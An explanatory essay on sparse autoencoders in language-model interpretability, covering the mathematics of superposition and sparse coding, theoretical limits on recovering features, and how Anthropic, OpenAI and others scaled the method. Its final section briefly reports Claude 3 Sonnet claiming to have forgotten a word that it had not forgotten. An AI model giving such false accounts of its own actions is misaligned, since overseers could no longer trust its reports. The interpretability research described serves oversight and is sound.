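# The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders, and what it shows about putting methods before theory in interpretability

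## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it meant to do?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It takes the vector of numbers that a language model computes for a word and rewrites it as a sum of a few parts, chosen from a stock of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can understand, such as legal terminology or a DNA sequence. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks compute by analyzing their internals. Between 2023 and 2025, sparse autoencoders became the field's main tool. They then lost standing, as researchers documented faults in the parts and simpler methods did better on practical tasks. The episode bears on whether a field should work out what it is looking for before it builds tools to find it.

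### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Later layers work from earlier activations, so any information they use about the text must be present in those activations in some form.

A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its output is one entry in the vector. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, researchers can record every neuron in a network, silence or stimulate it, and test the response to any input. But a neuron seldom has one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,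 HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and seeing one fire isn't enough to tell which of its triggers was present.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in Korean". Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in activation space, which may run across many neurons, though they dispute the exact definition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network could store the extra features by giving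 them slightly overlapping directions.

When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because then few are active together. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, and left open how far the result applies to real networks.

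Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as an equation. With slightly different letters, it reads:

$$x = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here *x* is the activation, *v*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the strength of that feature on this token, which is zero for nearly every *j*. A researcher can observe only *x*, so a sparse autoencoder is meant to estimate the directions and strengths together.

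### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output through a bottleneck. The bottleneck is often a narrow middle layer, but a sparse autoencoder has a middle layer wider than its input and instead limits how many of that layer's units are active at once. These units are called latents. Many papers also call them "features", which blurs the difference between what the autoencoder produces and what the model being studied is supposed to contain.

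The version that Bricken and colleagues trained has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the activation, a vector of *n* numbers.
- *z* holds the values of the *m* latents, where *m* is larger than *n*.
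- *W*enc is a matrix with one row for each latent. The encoder compares the activation with each row, and a close match gives that latent a high value.
- *b*enc holds one offset for each latent and sets how close the match must be.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone.
- *W*dec is a matrix with one column for each latent. The columns, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, are directions in activation space, and together they form the dictionary.
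- *b*dec is a vector of *n* numbers that the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end.
- *x̂* is the reconstruction, the copy of the activation that the decoder builds from the active latents.
- The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the latent values, and λ is a number that the researcher picks to set the price of activity.

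Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to lower the average loss over a large collection of activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. In autoencoders this large, many latents can stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, and 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder when they did.

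The loss needs both terms. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ReLU alone leaves many small positive values. Without a sparsity penalty, an autoencoder could copy its input through a dense mixture of latents without separating the features in it. A larger penalty weight λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy, and a smaller λ does the reverse. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

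The loss penalizes the sum of the latent values as a substitute for L0, the number of active latents. L0 changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, whereas the sum changes smoothly. But the sum also penalizes large latent values. Suppose a single feature has strength 1 and a latent points in exactly the right direction. If the latent has value *z*, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, training pushes the latent to 0.9, below the feature's strength. The penalty can also fall without any change in the number of active latents, since halving every latent value and doubling every dictionary direction halves the sum and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding each column of *W*dec at length one.

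Later designs changed how the encoder keeps latents at zero. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes negative values and relies on the penalty to push down the rest. A TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and zeroes all others, so it needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which zeroes each latent below its own learned threshold and is trained with a loss that directly penalises the number of active latents.

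Suppose five latents have values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.2 before the activation function is applied. ReLU keeps the first four. Lowering every offset by 0.1 removes the two weak ones but also reduces the strong ones to 0.8 and 0.5. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps 0.9 and 0.6 unchanged, and so does JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.3. If a token has only one strong latent, TopK still keeps two latents, while JumpReLU keeps one. Another variant, BatchTopK, fixes the total number of latents kept across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others.

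None of these losses contains a term for whether the latents are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity, which the objective rewards, and recovering some specified structure in the model. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide autoencoder with a latent for every point in the space could reconstruct everything perfectly using one active latent per token, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

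### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows how the encoder can pull overlapping features apart, and where it fails. It follows the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which uses the same directions to store features and to read them out, with a ReLU at the end. Place three features of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

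Each of these vectors has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. Suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are these same three vectors, and the offsets are zero.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then *x* = *v*₁. The encoder computes the three dot products, which are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, giving *z* = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly *v*₁. Without the ReLU, the decoder would return *v*₁ − ½*v*₂ − ½*v*₃, which equals 1.5*v*₁.

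Next let features 1 and 2 both be active at strength 1, so that *x* = *v*₁ + *v*₂. The dot product with *v*₁ is 1 − ½ = ½. With *v*₂ it is also ½, and with *v*₃ it is −1. After the ReLU, *z* = (½, ½, 0). The correct two latents fire, but each at half the correct strength, so the reconstruction is half of *x*. If feature 1 stays at strength 1 but feature 2 has a strength of only 0.4, the dot product with *v*₂ is 0.4 − ½ = −0.1. The ReLU sets this to 0, so the second latent doesn't fire even though feature 2 is active. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and *x* is zero, so no method could distinguish this activation from one with no active features.

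How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then about one in a hundred of the tokens with any active feature will have more than one. If each is active on half of all tokens, the share rises to four in seven. Sparsity is therefore important both as an assumption about the model and as a requirement for the latents.

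The example simplifies the task by giving the encoder the correct directions. A real sparse autoencoder has to learn them from activations alone, and when it can do so is a separate problem.

### What researchers hoped for

The most ambitious hope was for a complete decomposition, a dictionary with a latent for every feature and nothing important left over. Elhage and colleagues wanted this for safety. Someone who could list all of a model's features could begin to make claims about all of them, such as that the model contains no mechanism of a certain harmful type. Researchers have called this plan "enumerative safety". It is limited by the quality of the reconstruction, because a claim about every latent does not cover the part of the activation that the latents miss.

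Researchers also hoped that each latent would represent a crisp concept. Bricken and colleagues wanted a person to be able to state when a latent fires, and wanted its effects on later layers to be consistent with that description. A stronger version of this hope is that the latents match the model's own units. According to Korznikov and colleagues, a fundamental premise of the method is that training for reconstruction and sparsity will align the learned directions with the true ones. Even a dictionary with ten thousand crisp latents could miss much of what the model represents.

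Sparse autoencoders were also meant for discovery. Training one takes no labels, so nobody has to name a concept in advance, and the dictionary may contain something that nobody thought to look for. Of the intended uses, this one depends least on the quality of the latents, because even an imprecise or partial latent can lead a researcher to something unexpected, which other methods can then confirm or rule out.

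People weighted these hopes differently. In a comment on a post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reassessed the method, the researcher Sam Marks reproduced an exchange about it from X. One participant, speaking for the team's work, listed the initial hopes as finding unknown unknowns, representing them crisply and, ideally, decomposing the model completely, and added that discovery alone is a weaker claim. Marks had never counted on a complete decomposition. He had treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy clustering tool loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He also put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thought most of the value lay in overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolates that reasoning. Missing or muddled latents are therefore a serious problem for enumerative safety but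 a much smaller one for what Marks wanted.

### Probes and steering

The method that sparse autoencoders most often had to compete with is older and simpler. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to detect a chosen property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers, because they take a reading at some layer and leave the model unchanged. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes

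$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where *w* is a direction in activation space, *b* is an offset, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets *w* and *b* from examples, such as prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. A good score means that the information is present in the activation in an easily readable form. It does not mean that the model uses it. And since the researcher must choose the property and collect the labels first, a probe is poorly suited to discovery.

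A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few latents, or just one in the strictest form. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a separate probe to every latent for each task, and recorded the best. This directly tests crispness, at least for concepts that people already have names for, because if the dictionary has a latent for the concept, that latent should be enough. The DeepMind team whose post Marks was answering also allowed probes to use up to 50 latents. One way it chose them was to rank latents by how much their average values differed between positive and negative examples.

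The team had reason to expect sparse probes to do well on unfamiliar data. A probe on the full activation has a weight for every dimension, so it can fit accidents of the training examples, such as punctuation that happens to differ between harmful and harmless prompts. A probe restricted to a handful of meaningful latents is less able to do this. But the encoder loses some of the activation's information when it computes the latents, so a sparse probe has less to draw on.

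Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher picks a latent *i*, moves it from its value *z*ᵢ to a new value *z*ᵢ′, and passes on

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

Setting *z*ᵢ′ to zero removes the latent's contribution. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form because it leaves the reconstruction error in place. Feeding the model an edited reconstruction instead would also delete whatever the autoencoder had failed to copy, and a researcher could not separate the effect of the edit from the effect of that loss. Steering does not need a sparse autoencoder, however. A common alternative subtracts the average activation on examples that lack a property from the average on examples that have it, and uses the difference as the direction.

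### Method first or theory first

In method-first research, researchers build and improve a technique before they have a theory of what it should recover. In theory-first research, they define what they are looking for, and under what conditions it could be found, before building techniques at scale.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark", with no systematic way to know whether the features they extracted were good ones. Whether that is a fault is debatable, as a short exchange in the comments on the DeepMind post shows. The DeepMind team had tried an extra penalty to stop latents from firing too often, and a commenter objected that the penalty matched no mathematical definition except an ad hoc one. A team member replied that ad hoc definitions are dangerous but ad hoc training procedures are not, as long as the evaluation measures what one cares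 about, and that such procedures have long worked surprisingly well in machine learning. The commenter accepted that condition but doubted that the field met it. The evaluation in question used automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when that latent fires, and he did not think these scores reliably captured what researchers wanted to know.

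## How much theory supported the method when researchers adopted it?

Sparse autoencoders had more theory behind them than the label "method-first" suggests. By the end of 2024, researchers could draw on almost thirty years of neuroscience and signal processing, and on experiments in which small networks stored more features than they had dimensions. But much of the mathematics assumed a known dictionary, and nobody had shown that language models met the conditions it required.

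### Sparse coding in neuroscience

The method descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used to explain how the brain represents images. In the first area of the cortex to process vision, each simple cell responds to edges at a particular angle within a small patch of the visual field. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) describe their earlier finding that an algorithm trained to represent natural images with few active units develops units with the same properties, even though it is given no information about edges or the brain.

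Sparse coding minimizes almost the same loss as a ReLU autoencoder. In place of latent values, it has a code that lists how strongly each of the dictionary's directions contributes to an example. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the code of every example, and the second holds the codes fixed and adjusts the dictionary (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*). A sparse autoencoder replaces the first step with an encoder that computes each code in one pass.

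Olshausen and Field were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has dimensions. These elements cannot all be at right angles to one another, so several may match the same input, and a sparse code uses only those needed to represent it. Whether one element is used therefore depends on the others. As Olshausen and Field pointed out, this means the code is not a purely linear function of the input.

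This was a good reason to expect sparsity to reveal real structure. But Olshausen and Field could compare their units with recordings from living cells, whereas a researcher who studies a language model has no independent record of its features.

### What the toy models established

Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They generated lists of numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They then trained a small network to compress the list into fewer dimensions and restore it. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important when the features were never zero. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a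 pentagon.

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the features are equally important and each is independently active with probability *p*. The network can store the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂, then read the first feature as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and the second as ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both readings are exact unless the features are active together, and the average loss is *p*²/3. Alternatively, the network can store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second, for a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss whenever *p* is below 4/7. If *p* is 0.01, the loss from sharing is about a hundredth as large.

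Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated parts of the work, so the evidence for superposition in toy networks is strong. The evidence for superposition in language models was indirect. Elhage and colleagues noted that their toy networks, like real ones, contained both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. This similarity supports the theory only modestly, because researchers had proposed superposition to explain neurons with several meanings. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would.

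The experiments also didn't test whether a sparse autoencoder could find the features. Training compared each toy network's output with the true list of features, but a sparse autoencoder receives only the compressed vector. Elhage and colleagues described finding the feature directions after training as a relatively standard sparse coding problem, but a massive one. Nobody would know how many features to look for, and the dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times wider than the layer.

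### When a sparse code is unique

An overcomplete dictionary can reproduce the same activation with infinitely many codes. Recovery is possible only if something distinguishes one code from the rest, and the natural candidate is the code with the fewest active entries. In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, Donoho and Elad (2003) studied when that code can be found.

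The classical guarantee depends on the dictionary's coherence, μ. This is the largest overlap between two of its directions, measured as the size of the dot product when every direction has length one. A code is certain to be the only one of its sparsity or better if its number of active entries is below

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

To prove this, suppose two different codes give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives coefficients *c*ⱼ for which the sum of *c*ⱼ*d*ⱼ is zero. Let *q* be the number of nonzero coefficients, and let *c*ᵢ be the largest in size. Taking the dot product of the sum with *d*ᵢ shows that the other *q* − 1 terms must together cancel *c*ᵢ. Each contributes at most μ|*c*ᵢ|, so (*q* − 1)μ must be at least 1, and *q* must be at least 1 + 1/μ. If each code has fewer than half that many active entries, their difference has too few nonzero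 coefficients, so the two codes cannot give the same activation.

In the earlier example of three features in a plane, any two directions have a dot product of −½, so μ is 0.5. The bound is 1.5, and the guarantee covers only one active feature. With two active features, recovery can fail:

$$v_1 + v_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) = -v_3$$

If coefficients can be negative, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation, and the sparser code is the wrong one. A ReLU latent cannot be negative, which rules out the second code. Among the non-negative codes that produce this activation, only (1, 1, 0) has fewer than three active entries. Recovery can still be possible where the guarantee does not apply, but it needs an extra assumption about the features, in this case that their coefficients are non-negative.

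The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes too. O'Neill and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,896 directions on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, at a layer with 768 dimensions. A standard limit called the Welch bound implies that any dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least 0.035. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active latents, but their sparse autoencoder used about 36 on an average token.

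Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives less strict conditions. The number of dimensions needed to recover *k* active features out of *N* grows only in proportion to *k* log(*N*/*k*). For 36 out of 16,896, this expression is about 221, well below 768, although the unknown constant of proportionality could raise the requirement above 768. The result also requires the features' directions to be well spread, as random directions usually are. Nobody had shown that a trained model's features are spread in this way, and related features often point in similar directions.

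### Learning the dictionary as well

These results all assume a known dictionary. A sparse autoencoder must also learn the dictionary, which requires stronger conditions because the data must contain enough information to identify the directions. Some ambiguity is harmless, because the latents can come in any order and a longer direction with a smaller coefficient gives the same reconstruction.

Features that occur together pose a more serious problem. If two features are always active together at equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and no method could distinguish them from a single feature. If each also occurs alone, some activations lie along each direction and reveal it. A commenter on the post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* pointed out a related problem, that the plane spanned by two features has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular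 axes and the training data don't label the pair the experimenters chose. The pattern of sparse activity can identify that pair, but only if the features occur in enough different combinations. Researchers could not check this in a language model without already knowing its features.

Some proofs covered autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues discuss results from 2018 and 2019 showing that training can preserve or improve the learned dictionary if the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. These proofs do not establish that training finds the true dictionary from an arbitrary start.

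### The amortisation gap

Even with the right dictionary, an encoder can give the wrong code. Sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for every activation. To save computation, a sparse autoencoder instead uses one trained encoder for all activations, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code every time.

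O'Neill and colleagues proved that the standard encoder, which applies one linear step and then a nonlinearity, cannot recover every sparse code if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together. This holds even when the correct code is unique.

The three-feature example shows why. To read feature 1, the encoder needs a row *e* with *e*·*v*₁ = 1. The reading must stay at 1 if feature 2 or feature 3 also becomes active, so *e*·*v*₂ and *e*·*v*₃ must both be zero. But *v*₂ and *v*₃ span the whole plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and that contradicts *e*·*v*₁ = 1. An offset doesn't help, because the reading has to be correct at every strength. This is why the encoder in the earlier example returned (½, ½, 0) when features 1 and 2 were active, although a search over non-negative codes would find (1, 1, 0).

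The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out perfect recovery of all codes but allows good recovery of most. To measure the gap in practice, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the methods had to learn both dictionary and codes, sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better than a sparse autoencoder did. The results on GPT-2 were less clear. Latents from an autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder had a median automated interpretability score of 0.83, while those from the standard design and sparse coding both scored about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues suspected that sparse coding was poorly tuned, and they had no explanation for the larger encoder's advantage.

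It is also debatable whether researchers should close the gap. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder partly because they worried that a more powerful one would extract features the model does not use. This worry is reasonable because a single layer of a network is far less powerful than compressed sensing algorithms. If a solver separates a feature from the rest of the activation but later layers cannot, the model may be unable to use that feature. O'Neill and colleagues replied that a one-step encoder is too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of computation. To settle the question, researchers would have needed an account of how a model uses its own features.

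### Warnings in 2024

In the mathematics so far, an activation is a sum of features that each have one direction. Several researchers questioned this picture in 2024. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in a post called *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that evidence that some features are directions does not establish that a model consists entirely of such features. This distinction matters more for enumerative safety, which requires the dictionary to cover everything relevant, than for steering, which requires only that one direction has the intended effect.

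Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function that maps some set of inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location, while breeds of dog exclude one another.

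They used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes that the points formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order. They found similar circles in Mistral 7B. They also intervened on the activations of Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models use these circles in calendar arithmetic.

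Two latents in a sparse autoencoder could span the plane of a circular feature, but both would have to fire to reproduce it. Engels and colleagues explain that the sparsity penalty discourages this and favours many latents with similar directions. A dictionary with one latent for each day of the week could therefore score well on reconstruction and sparsity while splitting a single two-dimensional feature into seven pieces.

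Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a post written at the research organization Apollo Research, argued that the superposition hypothesis explains why directions overlap but not why the directions for the weekdays are in order. The decoder matrix contains this order, but Mendel did not accept a huge matrix of numbers as an explanation, since the model's own weights would serve just as well. He thought a better account might need a collection of separate explanations, some additional concepts, or a new theory.

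Later evidence limits what the weekday example can show. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took passages of web text containing a weekday, substituted each of the other six days, and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions from each version's activation. The results fell into seven clusters, and natural text did not systematically fill the spaces between them. Separate latents for the days may therefore capture which day a passage mentions, but not the order of the days.

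### No agreed definition and no recovery proof

Researchers had no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a model might discover a chemical structure that nobody yet recognizes. They preferred the third, any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to a feature that researchers have seen only in superposition. They also warned against settling on a definition too early.

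The definition of a feature affects what counts as success. Engels and colleagues count the weekday circle as one feature, but under Elhage and colleagues' definition it would be seven if a larger network gave each day its own neuron. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes another requirement, that features should be a property of the model's weights and recognizable without the full dataset. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations on a particular collection of text, so its latents may not meet that requirement.

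There was also no proof that a low training loss on a language model's activations means that the latents match its features. Theorems giving conditions under which sparse autoencoders recover features came in 2025 and 2026. Without such conditions, the wrong dictionary can have the lower loss. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when active, that sometimes occur alone and sometimes together. Two latents, one along each feature, reconstruct every activation, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ when both fire. Now add a third latent halfway between them that fires alone when both features are active. Its value is √2, so the penalty drops to about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still exact. A standard ReLU encoder can do this with rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (√2, √2) and offsets of 0, 0 and −√2. The dictionary with three latents therefore has the lower loss, although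 the model has only two features.

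## Why did sparse autoencoders spread so quickly in 2023 and 2024?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders without proof that the method recovers a model's true features. They did so because it kept producing readable latents as they moved to larger models, and because the work was easy to join. A newcomer could start from public code, train an autoencoder without labels and try to improve its loss. The papers that drove this growth also stated many of the method's limits.

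### From simulated data to language models

The method began with a recovery test. In 2022, a team at the AI company Conjecture built artificial activations from features it had chosen itself, then checked whether sparse coding could find them. Contrary to some initial expectations, according to Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an autoencoder with one hidden layer and a penalty on its latent values was enough. In the slides *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge name the score they used, mean max cosine similarity:

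$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i\, \cos(v_j, d_i)$$

For each of the *N* true features *v*ⱼ, this metric finds the most similar dictionary direction *d*ᵢ, then averages the similarities. A score of 1 means every feature has a matching direction. Extra directions that match nothing don't lower the score.

Nobody can compute this score for a language model, because its true features are unknown. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the method struggled on real models at first and then showed promise on extremely small ones. The Conjecture researchers had tried it on a six-layer language model whose activations had only 64 dimensions.

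In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They compared the autoencoders' latents with random directions, the axes of the activation space, and directions found by two older decomposition methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). They gave each direction an automated interpretability score, which was the correlation between its actual activity and the activity a language model predicted from a description of it.

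A dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions scored far better than the alternatives in early layers, but it was level with ICA by layer 4 and showed minimal improvement in the final layer. Scores also varied widely within a dictionary. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, a latent for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

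Cunningham and colleagues then tested whether latents affected the model's output. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied latent values from that run into the original one, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those from the Vanessa version. To get equally close, they had to copy fewer latents than PCA directions. They concluded that a scalable, unsupervised method could resolve superposition in language models, though their evidence came from models with at most 410 million parameters.

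### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic arrived at sparse autoencoders after trying alternatives. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain why using an example network with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Another alternative, standard dictionary learning, had problems with overfitting, whereas a sparse autoencoder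 could easily handle billions of activations.

The team studied a single-layer model and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One author scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. In another test, a language model used the description of a latent or neuron to predict which tokens that latent or neuron made more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

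Readable latents could reflect patterns in the text and have little to do with the model. To check this, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. They also trained a second model from a different random start and matched each latent to the most similar one from that model. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These checks are good evidence that some of the structure the autoencoder found came from training the model, but they do not show that each latent is one of the model's own units.

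Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's effect on the model's loss the dictionary preserved. Replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the effect. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt", because each further gain might require many more latents. They also doubted that their latents were completely free of mixed meanings.

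They wrote that much of mechanistic interpretability now seemed to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". This made the method attractive to AI companies, which knew how to solve problems of that kind.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Eight months later, the same group applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million in use.

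The best-known latent, labeled "the Golden Gate Bridge", comes from that dictionary. The first evidence for the label was the text on which the latent fired. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (text unrelated to the label) to 3 (text that the latent cleanly identified). The strong activations fitted the label very well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened.

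These ratings measure specificity, or whether the bridge is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity, or whether the latent fires when the bridge is present, was harder to measure because the team had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the bridge latent had a higher average activation than any other latent. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

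The last test was steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This evidence is separate from the ratings, because the label came from text on which the latent fired, and the latent did not normally fire on the prompt used here. The test shows that the direction pushes the model's output towards the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of how the model uses the direction at ordinary strengths.

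The team tested a latent for errors in code more thoroughly, trying to rule out narrower labels. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos in code. Turning the latent up on correct code made the model invent an error message, and turning it strongly down on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

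Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and three others because their meanings were straightforward, and warned that these four were not representative. But they compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and found that a language model could explain the latents significantly better on average. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. This is reasonable evidence that the dictionary captured something inspecting neurons would have missed.

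### Why the method was easy to adopt

Unsupervised training made each dictionary reusable. Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary once and could then search it for latents, often with only one or a few prompts, instead of collecting examples for every concept. In one test, they told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It could not do this, but it replied that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before this reply. When the team set this latent to twice its maximum value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. The team had not predicted that this latent would be involved.

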